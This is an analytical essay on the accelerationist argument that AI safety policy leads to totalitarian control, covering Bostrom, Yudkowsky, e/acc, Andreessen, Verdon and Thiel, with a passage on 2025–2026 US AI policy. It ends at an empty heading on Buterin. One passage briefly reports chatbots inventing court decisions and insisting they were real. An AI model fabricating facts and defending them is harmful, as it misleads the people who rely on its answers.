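# The accelerationist claim that AI safety leads to totalitarian control

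## AI safety and effective accelerationism before June 2023

Since 2022, a loose group of technologists and investors has argued that efforts to make artificial intelligence safe will lead to totalitarian control, with censorship, surveillance and a small elite deciding who may build AI. The best-known people making this argument are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon helped found effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible, guided by markets rather than regulators.

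AI safety covers research and policy that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The most severe possibility, called existential risk, is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the technical work is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Policy proposals come in three kinds. Output rules restrict what an AI system may say or produce. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before building or releasing a system. Development limits ban, pause or cap the training of more capable systems. A government could adopt any of these without the others, and they require very different amounts of policing, so much of the dispute depends on which one a critic means.

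Accelerationists who want to show where safety thinking leads usually point to a philosophy paper from 2019 and a magazine article from March 2023.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. An atomic bomb happens to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and eventually some would have.

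The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

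Bostrom sees limited promise in holding back technology or changing people's motives. His two general remedies are preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He sketches what such policing could look like at full strength in a "High-tech Panopticon", where everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and algorithms classify what the wearer is doing. Suspicious cases go to a "freedom officer", who can ask for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

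He recommends much less than this. He writes that the analysis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he does not judge whether they do. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government committed to a bad ideology might never permit an alternative. His practical suggestions are modest and include tracking key biological materials and checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories.

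Critics can quote other passages, however. A surveillance system takes years to build and a black ball might leave only days to respond, so Bostrom argues that the system might have to be built in advance and kept on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and says the risk might be worth accepting. He also writes that if one misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, a state that declined to monitor its citizens out of regard for their freedom would be "a delinquent member of the international community".

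The paper discusses AI only briefly. It lists AI among technologies that might tempt states into destructive action, and an endnote describes a race toward superintelligence in which a leading developer must launch an unsafe system or lose its lead. Those dangers come from a few powerful actors, and Bostrom doubts that watching private citizens would help much against them. The freedom tag is meant for weapons that individuals could make at home. His argument therefore supports universal surveillance because of AI only if anyone could use AI for mass destruction and no defence could match it.

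### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He proposed an alternative in TIME on 29 March.

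His premise is that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die, and that nobody gets a second try. He therefore calls for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) on which companies train AI. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lower the cap over the years as algorithms become more efficient, and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

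That last sentence became the best known. In notes he added to the TIME text over the next two days, Yudkowsky denied proposing a nuclear first strike and said the risk he accepted was nuclear retaliation by the other side. He conceded that attacking a country that had signed no agreement would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He also insisted on the difference between lawful and unlawful force, but granted that critics could reasonably think his treaty did not justify the force it might require. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he proposes collecting the specialized chips in a limited number of data centres and allowing their use only under international supervision. He also complains that some accelerationists misquote him as calling for the bombing of data centres in general.

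This is close to the strictest form of a development limit. It doesn't restrict what an AI may say or monitor private citizens, and its coercion falls on chip sellers, data-centre operators and uncooperative states. That makes it narrower than the freedom tag, though its last resort is war. It might not stay narrow, because a ceiling that keeps falling would bring smaller and more common machines under inspection.

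### The physics of e/acc

Beff Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022, and a newsletter by four pseudonymous authors (Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle) set out the idea. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had long promoted AI safety research. Jezos has admitted that the half-joking announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", as Nadia Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The idea still spread, and Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, took an interest. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Verdon.

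The founders took from the British philosopher Nick Land the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. In Land's version, the "techno-capital machine" has goals of its own, nobody can stop it, and it may not run for humanity's benefit. E/acc kept the idea of the machine without this dark outlook, and older accelerationists were unimpressed. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post from that older scene, calls e/acc "a centrist accelerationism" and cites with relish a tweet in which Tan described himself as a moderate Democrat.

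*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points in Jezos's newsletter, sets out the theory. It opens with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which is that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture the energy and disperse it. The supporting result is the Jarzynski-Crooks theorem, which implies roughly that a process becomes exponentially more likely than its exact reverse as it dissipates more energy. The *Notes* conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy.

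In e/acc's account, living things capture free energy, and more copies capture it faster, so physics favours replication and therefore evolution. Intelligence is the same process of adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it finds patterns that lead to resources. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. They also compete for resources, and capitalism directs those resources to whichever of them are useful to civilization. E/acc aims to speed this process up and so follow the "will of the universe".

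The case for markets over central control relies on a theorem from evolutionary biology. Ronald Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Applied to an industry, this means that competition raises average quality by letting better firms grow, so regulation that makes firms alike slows improvement. The *Notes* add that planners would fail in any case, because their models are too simple, information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top damages everything beneath. The objection in e/acc's founding theory to a "CCP-style panopticon" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) is mainly practical, because even with complete observation, no model that humans can read could capture so chaotic a system.

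The physics argument has gaps, because the Jarzynski-Crooks result compares a process with its own reverse and does not rank whole futures by how much energy they use. Even if the ranking were right, a physical tendency would not show what is good, as a reader objected in a comment beneath the post. For example, a doctor could not justify refusing to treat a patient's cancer by saying that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the ecosystem, even if his science were flawless. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) makes a political version of this objection and accuses e/acc itself of authoritarianism, arguing that it subordinates human dignity to a technological imperative that it presents as inevitable.

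The *Notes* answer this only in part. They treat life and intelligence as a very special state of matter that deserves to persist and spread, a value judgment that does not follow from thermodynamics. They predict, without evidence, that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones. They also state "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the civilization they want to grow need not be human. Andreessen gave a better answer in 2023, when he argued that stagnation harms human welfare and makes politics zero-sum. This is an ordinary moral argument that does not depend on physics, and a safety advocate can weigh it against the risks in terms of human welfare.

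The limit of Fisher's theorem that matters more for the dispute over safety is that it doesn't account for how bad the worst outcome could be. Variance helps when failed experiments stay small and the survivors carry on, but a black ball, or the AI that Yudkowsky fears, would leave no survivors. Jezos has granted that more variance brings more potential for downside as well as upside, so how much variance to welcome depends on the severity of that worst outcome.

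### Hall monitors and panopticons

The political charge had already been made by early March 2023, in a conversation on Twitter's live audio service between Jezos, bayeslord, Andreessen and Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit. Typed notes titled *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* record the conversation in approximate wording ("pmarca" is Andreessen's Twitter name). It took place as the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto BitTorrent, some weeks before Yudkowsky's article, so the article cannot have set off the hostility.

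Jezos recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and the "hallmonitor complex", his name for people who seek to control the lives of others. Bayeslord cited Bostrom's paper as part of e/acc's origin. "Super paraphrasing", he said it recommended a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government. He had found this unsettling as political influence grew among people like Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who funded effective altruist causes until his exchange collapsed in November 2022. The paraphrase omits Bostrom's condition that civilization would need such powers to survive certain inventions. Bostrom declines to say whether it should acquire them, all things considered.

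Jezos went further and said that slowing technology down and vying for control "are the same goal". He again drew on Fisher, reasoning that whoever wants to control a system must first make it uniform and predictable. That may be so, but some people want a technology slowed simply because they are afraid of it. Jezos also failed to distinguish between different measures when he told his opponents to stop "neutering" models, stop censoring and stop regulating "who can do what".

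When Masad asked about regulating GPUs, bayeslord replied that people had suggested it, along with licences for training models. He added that chips were the most fragile point in the supply chain. Jezos pictured Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, selling only to "priesthood approved orgs". They correctly guessed that safety advocates would try to control AI through chips. Yudkowsky called for every GPU to be tracked that same month, though he wanted to stop everyone, including governments, rather than exempt an approved group.

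The accelerationist criticism was not aimed at alignment research itself. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord calling such research valuable "reliability engineering" and saying he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". In the March conversation he also disavowed any violence in e/acc's name.

Andreessen made the comparison with totalitarianism. He described a priestly class of intellectuals in San Francisco or Oxford who would work out the best path for civilization and impose it through the state, and he called this "the communist impulse". He told the others that Lenin had spent decades as an exiled crank writing articles that nobody read, until the German government put him on a train to Russia in 1917. His moral was to "beware of scribblers". This is weak evidence about AI safety, since it shows that followers of an obscure doctrine can take power but not that AI safety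 advocates would rule as Lenin did. Andreessen said he was not predicting such an outcome but would not be surprised by it. His argument about European regulation was stronger. He said the EU's data protection law had strengthened the large incumbents, and that global companies tend to apply the strictest regime everywhere. He published the argument that June.

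## Marc Andreessen's two texts of 2023 and the replies to them

The argument appeared on 6 June 2023 in Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Much of the essay is about AI's benefits, and Andreessen expects every child to have an infinitely patient AI tutor. He treats public fear of AI as a moral panic like those that met electric lighting and cars. He then considers five risks, rejecting four (that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality) and accepting only that it will help bad people do bad things.

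Andreessen makes separate political arguments against output rules, licensing and a ban. They rest on different evidence, and any one could be wrong even if the others are right.

### Speech codes, cartels and black helicopters

Andreessen bases his argument about speech on social media, which he knew well as a board member of Facebook. He concedes that no country allows absolute free speech and that nearly all forbid material such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a framework exists for restricting even the worst content, government agencies and activist groups will demand that it cover more and more: "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He expects the same to happen to AI, with far higher stakes, because AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world". If people come to learn, work and deal with officials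 through AI systems, a rule about what those systems may say will affect much more of their lives than a rule about social media posts.

Andreessen argues against licensing with an idea from economics that Bruce Yandle named in 1983. Campaigns for regulation tend to unite "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the cause, with "Bootleggers", who profit from it. Under Prohibition, devout Christians wanted alcohol gone, and smugglers grew rich because the law had removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear that AI will cause extinction, while the Bootleggers are chief executives who want a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from startups and open-source rivals. This is regulatory capture, in which leading firms bend the rules to shut out competitors. He says the Bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress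 passed after the financial crisis. Its supporters promised to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger. He thinks the pattern holds "even when the Baptists are right", so this argument doesn't depend on AI being safe.

The charge of totalitarianism in its full form comes in the argument against a ban. Andreessen grants that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and that some people would ban it for that reason. His reply runs roughly as follows:

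1. Building AI takes only maths and code, which anyone can learn from free courses and copy from open-source projects.
2. A government could therefore stop it only by monitoring and controlling all computers, perhaps through a world government whose agents arrive in black helicopters to seize GPUs.
3. Oppression on that scale would leave no society to protect.
4. A ban would therefore destroy what it was meant to save.

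The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Andreessen contrasts AI with plutonium, which is hard to get. Bostrom entertained universal surveillance as a defence against weapons that anyone could make, but Andreessen rules it out as too destructive. Limits on AI might not need such surveillance if dangerous systems require large numbers of specialized chips as well as code. In any case, his conclusion is about banning AI to prevent misuse. Requiring large developers to accept audits or report test results would not involve watching home computers, and he doesn't argue that it would.

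Andreessen deals with extinction separately and briefly. He says AI is not alive, so it has no goals and will no more come to life "than your toaster will". He calls the people who fear it an apocalypse cult and asks what would falsify their hypothesis. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, finds it implausible that AI will kill everyone but complains that Andreessen responds to the question with name-calling. He also notes that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" in the opening pages but describes it as mere code when someone suggests it might do harm. Calling it code is not very reassuring, because code can do things nobody designed it to do. Jacobs points out that chatbots had invented court decisions and insisted they were real. Andreessen's demand for evidence is fairer. He asks how anyone would know that a danger zone was near, a question that testing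 and reporting rules are meant to answer.

Andreessen would first rely on existing criminal law to deal with misuse of AI. Hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, and he says he knows of no proposed misuse of AI that is legal. Since prosecution usually comes after the harm, he also wants governments and companies to use AI for cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists, and to verify real people and videos with cryptographic signatures. These measures help against criminals whom the police can catch or the defences can stop, but do little about accidents in which nobody broke the law or attacks that develop faster than the defences.

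Andreessen ranks China achieving global dominance as the highest risk. He says China sees AI as a means of authoritarian population control, and he borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy in response: "We win, they lose."

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen followed the essay with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long creed in which most sentences start with "We believe". Techno-optimism is his name for the view that technology and free markets drive nearly all human progress and that people should speed them up. He explicitly endorses accelerationism and puts Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints". He also adopts Nick Land's idea of the techno-capital machine, but insists that it "works for us". The list of saints also includes the Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, whose 1909 manifesto Andreessen paraphrases. Andreessen names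 authoritarianism as an enemy, but Marinetti later helped write the founding manifesto of Italian fascism.

The *Manifesto* adds a list of enemies to the dispute over safety. Andreessen says they are bad ideas, not bad people. He writes that a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life has run for six decades under various names. He lists "existential risk" first, and the others include "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He traces many of these ideas to communism but does not show how. Further down, he adds statism, central planning, cartels, and "speech control and thought control". In June he had discussed extinction and harmful content under separate headings, but in October he treated them as two names for one campaign.

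In the *Manifesto*, Andreessen also writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that if an AI is prevented from existing, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". He has a reasonable point, because if AI finds cures, a year's delay means that some patients die who would have lived, and safety advocates should count those deaths. But a rushed system could kill people too, and those deaths belong in the same calculation. Calling only the deaths from delay murder assumes the answer before anyone has compared the two. It also resembles the precautionary reasoning that Andreessen calls "deeply immoral", because it condemns a policy today for deaths that nobody has yet observed.

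Some early critics of Andreessen's manifesto wanted to keep its optimism. *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (Jones, 2023), a Fortune newsletter published four days after the manifesto, called the text a "hallucination of a manifesto" in its headline.

### Did the speech rules grow?

Jacobs objects that the people who worry about AI are mostly not the people who wanted speech codes on social media, and cites Yudkowsky as someone who is hardly "woke". Andreessen partly knew this, since he mentions in his essay that people worried about extinction disliked how talk of "alignment" had drifted toward hate speech and misinformation, and that some of them wanted to rename their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". He nevertheless treats alignment as a programme for thought control, although the technical sense of the term implies no particular view about what a chatbot should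 say on politics.

The two subjects overlap, however, because many safety advocates want models to refuse to help make biological weapons, and that is an output rule. Andreessen would have a serious objection if every such rule led to political censorship, but he gives no case of this happening with AI, and his account of how it would happen comes from social media. Jacobs answers with a Latin maxim, *abusus non tollit usum*, meaning that the abuse of a thing does not rule out its use. Otherwise, he says, there could be no laws at all.

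Andreessen later gave evidence that escalating censorship is not inevitable even on social media, because the pressure for it can fall. In 2023 he wrote that the cycle of censorship could apparently run forever. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, an interview from the weeks after the 2024 election, he described a decade of "soft authoritarianism" in Silicon Valley and said it felt as if it had cracked. He was no less worried about AI, and called censorship there "a million times more dangerous" than on social media.

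The clearest test came on 23 July 2025, when President Donald Trump, whom Andreessen had supported, signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts a model's answers. The order covers only federal purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust the model it sells to everyone, and officials must decide what counts as neutral.

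Andreessen was therefore right that governments would want a say in what AI tells people, but wrong, at least in this case, about where the pressure would come from. The order targeted the "coastal elites" he blamed in 2023, and it did not grow out of an AI safety rule. It is also weak evidence for a slippery slope, since a purchasing condition is much less than a speech dictatorship and nothing in the order makes a wider rule inevitable.

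Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, which is closer to the kind of rule Andreessen had warned of. He had called "algorithmic bias" the mathematical counterpart of hate speech. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Who gets the cartel?

The Baptists and Bootleggers argument is harder to dismiss, because regulatory capture is common and large companies can afford lawyers that startups cannot. But Dodd-Frank is weaker evidence than Andreessen suggests, because banks may have grown for other reasons and one law cannot show that the Bootleggers always win. The effect of a rule also depends on whom it covers. A licence that every developer needs would favour the big companies, while a duty that applies only to the largest models puts the cost on those companies.

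The accusation has also become common in political disputes. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the charge (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Andreessen cites a trip to Washington in May 2024 as evidence of a planned cartel. In a clip played in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), he says that he and Horowitz met very senior White House staff, who told them that AI would be in the hands of two or three large companies under direct government control, and that there would be no startups. He has also recalled officials telling him outright not to fund AI startups. The conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes another version of his account, in which AI would be "a game of two or three big companies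 working closely with the government".

Klein asked Ben Buchanan, formerly the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, about the clip. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and was not sure whether this was the conversation. He did not flatly deny the account but pointed to the administration's record. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a long section on competition, and the administration issued guidance for agencies to buy from a wide range of vendors. In July 2024, two months after the trip, it published a report that found no evidence yet to justify restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Buchanan said the closest thing to regulation was a requirement that the top few laboratories share their safety test results. He said the laboratories had not known it was coming and were not all pleased, so the idea that they had asked for it was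 "simply not true".

OpenAI's Sam Altman also disputed the story. According to TechCrunch, he said he had met with the administration and other companies and had never heard of a plan to limit AI to a few firms. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports that in the same period he told an interviewer he wanted regulation only for "new and untested" work at the frontier. Altman had a stake in the matter, since OpenAI would surely have been one of the two or three firms allowed to continue.

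An earlier account suggests how both sides could be sincere. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes at length a July 2024 podcast in which Horowitz complained that White House officials thought they knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". That is a forecast about cost, and Buchanan told Klein much the same. He said the economics of scale push AI toward big companies, though the administration had pushed against this. Officials may have described a concentrated industry that they expected and would have to regulate, and Andreessen, who had been warning of an AI cartel since June 2023, may have heard a plan to create one. This is a guess, but it fits the public record better than a secret decision to abolish startups.

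Something like licensing did arrive in 2026, under Trump. His executive order of 2 June on AI and cybersecurity set up voluntary testing of the most capable models and stated explicitly that it created no licence. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, written before the government went further, took the order as a sign that accelerationists still had the upper hand. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using the models, as the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) notes, and the public lost access altogether. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The liberal Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, as does Dean Ball, who had worked on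 Trump's AI policy, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Ball adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

The episode supports Andreessen's distrust of licensing but not his account of who wants it. The companies he casts as Bootleggers lost sales and customers. But when officials decide case by case without a published standard, access to them becomes valuable, and well-connected firms gain whether or not they planned it.

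A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 raises the cartel question in a case that involves no licensing. Four subscribers to AI services are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions worth less. Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed. Amodei had recognised the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver.

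If the allegation is true, safety gave the leading companies a reason to restrain competition, much as Andreessen feared. But an agreement to slow their own products is different from a rule that keeps others out, and it could give startups time to catch up. The government did not endorse such an agreement. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant these companies an antitrust exemption.

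The plaintiffs are not accelerationists. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. He sees the danger of a cartel as a reason for public rules.

### Andreessen's money and his view of the state

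Andreessen writes that anyone paid to worry about AI is probably a Bootlegger. Jacobs followed one of the links supporting this charge and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. Jacobs also notes that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he gets richer as AI succeeds. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) reports that his firm manages $90 billion. The firm has invested in AI companies including xAI and Mistral. Fortune (2024) reported that when Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, they objected to AI rules that they feared could ban whole fields of mathematics and to a proposed tax that Andreessen said would end venture capital. Andreessen later gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump.

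Techdirt draws a harsher conclusion from the events of June 2026. It found no public protest from Andreessen or Horowitz when Trump restricted the most powerful models, and infers that they had wanted access to power all along. They do have access. Andreessen sits on the president's science and technology council, and top White House officials regularly call his firm before any other outsider about AI policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). None of this refutes what he wrote in 2023. An investor can be right about cartels, just as a salaried safety researcher can be right about extinction. But his interest is a reason to check his factual claims, especially his uncorroborated memory of a private meeting.

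Andreessen's view of the state is a more serious difficulty, one internal to his argument. The *Manifesto* names statism as an enemy and says that central planners know nothing. The June essay, however, calls for the private sector, scientists and governments to work "in concert" until American and Western AI achieves "absolute global dominance". Jacobs asks who will build all the defensive AI if government is so untrustworthy, and suspects that Andreessen welcomes government funding but objects to regulation.

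A partial answer is that a government can fund research and buy equipment without deciding who may write code, and that someone who fears domestic censors may reasonably fear the Chinese Communist Party more. But the programme would still give security agencies very capable AI for tasks such as hunting terrorists. Klein raised this problem with Buchanan, saying that many laws would be intolerable if a government could enforce them perfectly. Buchanan agreed that unchecked use of AI in law enforcement threatened basic rights, a danger Andreessen describes only in China.

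A company that partners with the state also does not get to keep the terms it chose. In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company had tried to hold the military to its terms of service.

In the Free Press interview, Andreessen said that every society in history has been an oligarchy, ruled by a small organized elite, and that the only question is whether the elite rules well. When the interviewer, Bari Weiss, asked whether he was a turncoat or had left a corrupt old oligarchy for a new one, he answered, "Both."

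## Verdon and Thiel on concentrated power, and Buterin's alternative, 2023 to 2026

Guillaume Verdon's main political aim is to stop any small elite from controlling AI. Unlike Andreessen, he does not accept rule by such a group as a fact of life. He explained why in a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), weeks after Forbes identified him as Beff Jezos. The unmasking had alarmed him. Reporters had contacted his investors, and he said that the people he criticized now knew "where to apply pressure" to silence him.

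### A centre that becomes a target

Verdon saw the interests of the large AI companies and the government converging. He argued that if the two got too close, they could form a "government backed AI cartel that could have absolute power over the people". People outside the cartel would have no AI, so they couldn't resist it. He even imagined the cartel persuading the public that AI had never existed.

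Verdon argued that good leaders would not solve the problem. He said that some of the people running big tech companies were good, but that a centralized structure "becomes a target" for anyone who wants to take it over. He compared this with quantum computing, his former field, in which engineers protect information by spreading it over many quantum bits, so that damage to one bit does not destroy the information. A hierarchy in which a few people control everything lacks this protection, because an attacker need only corrupt or buy those few.

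His example was OpenAI, whose board had dismissed Sam Altman the month before and nearly brought the company down. The episode shows how much can depend on a handful of people. But the board existed partly to keep the chief executive in check, and Altman was back within days, so the episode also shows the danger of a check failing.

Verdon thinks AI safety helps create the cartel by providing a justification for it. In 2023 he said only that a mindset of doom was "maybe instrumental" to regulatory capture. In June 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he offered a psychological explanation. He said people who fear AI cannot stand uncertainty, so they try to remove variety from the world until its future matches their model. If that were right, no amount of control would satisfy them, because some uncertainty always remains. But this is a claim about their motives, and the rules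 they propose may still be sensible.

Verdon told Fridman that concentrated control of AI was one of the biggest existential risks. He said it was far more likely than extinction by a rogue AI, because history has many examples of tyranny, while rogue AI is an idea from films. The history is a good reason to fear concentrated power. But minutes earlier he had refused to estimate the probability of AI doom, saying the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict. If so, he also has little basis for saying which of the two risks is more likely.

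### Separation of AI and state

Verdon's remedy in 2023 was "separation of AI and state", but he still said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he expected customers to avoid unreliable products as a result. Fridman read him four proposals from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers: independent audits, a third of research budgets for safety, compulsory precautions when a model shows dangerous capabilities, and liability. Verdon called the budget share arbitrary and predicted that private auditors would appear without a law, because buyers would want proof of reliability. Liability can deter companies, but only those that can pay for the harm, and only if someone survives to sue them.

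He also wants open-source models to stay close behind those of the leading companies, so that no company can dominate the market. In hardware, he worries that whoever captured any one of three companies could control the whole field. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs.

Guillaume Verdon discussed a "Second Amendment for AI" in a late 2024 interview with Reason and explained the idea on Manifold. He wants America to extend the First Amendment's protection of speech to what AI systems say, and to protect private ownership of AI computing power much as the Second Amendment protects guns. Otherwise, he said, a government could ban GPUs for everyone else and use its monopoly to gain still more power. He does not expect a supercomputer in every basement, but he wants a smaller gap in computing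 power and a personal AI that each user owns.

Verdon has a financial interest in this, and he admits that he is biased. His company, Extropic, is designing a new type of AI chip. It had raised about $14 million from early investors by late 2024, according to Reason, and Verdon now speaks of getting 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. Chips that efficient would bring powerful AI within reach of more people, though the owners of large data centres could buy them too.

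Hsu asked Verdon to describe the next ten years if safety advocates won. Verdon imagined a world government that absorbs the top laboratories and tells people they are not responsible enough to have AI. Its single, extremely powerful system would model how the public thinks and "engineer consent for anything", making democracy an illusion. Hsu said a ban would fail if even Singapore kept building, which is why it would require a world government. Verdon added that the rulers would have to control "every ounce of compute" and outlaw whole branches of knowledge. His conclusion follows if the aim is to stop advanced AI everywhere and permanently, and if people can build it in basements. He did not explain how a testing rule or a liability law would lead to that outcome.

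In the same interview, Verdon granted that most people who fear AI mean well, and said he worried more about their bosses. His view had been strengthened by the government's recent restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and he blamed the company for concentrating so much capability in one place. He said the problem would not have arisen if OpenAI and xAI had models of the same class. That looks doubtful, because the government later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well. Verdon also said he was aligned with the Trump administration and that its AI policy had been good so far. This seems at odds with his wish to keep AI apart from the state, since officials had just decided who could use a private company's models.

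His position on regulation has softened a little. He once favoured pure decentralization but now thinks some balance is right. He argues that because little information reaches the top of a hierarchy, those at the top should make only a few broad choices, as the Federal Reserve does. He therefore thinks some AI regulation might be acceptable one day, but that no current proposal has the right scope and that no regulation is best for now.

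### Thiel's one-world state

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, came to a similar fear independently of e/acc. He has argued for years that technological progress outside computing has largely stalled since about 1970, and he blames this partly on fear of what science might do. In an interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times in June 2025, he said that people who worry about nuclear war, climate change or AI tend to arrive at the same political answer, a world government. Thiel, a Christian, identified such a government with the Antichrist, who in his reading would win power by talking constantly about the end of the world. He developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. The Washington Post, which obtained recordings, reported that he gave Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples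 of such a figure.

Thiel does not dismiss the catastrophes. He wants to avoid both them and the world state, and thinks people talk far more about the catastrophes. He also has more modest hopes for AI than Verdon does, and supports it largely because he sees little else that could end the stagnation.

Thiel's political prediction has only limited historical support. Fear of nuclear war has been intense since 1945, but it has produced treaties and inspectors, not a world state. That fear also helped hold back nuclear power, which fits his account of stagnation better than his account of tyranny. Douthat suggested to him that an Antichrist might well use the surveillance and military technology he invests in. Thiel denied that he was building anything of the kind.

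### Buterin's defensive acceleration

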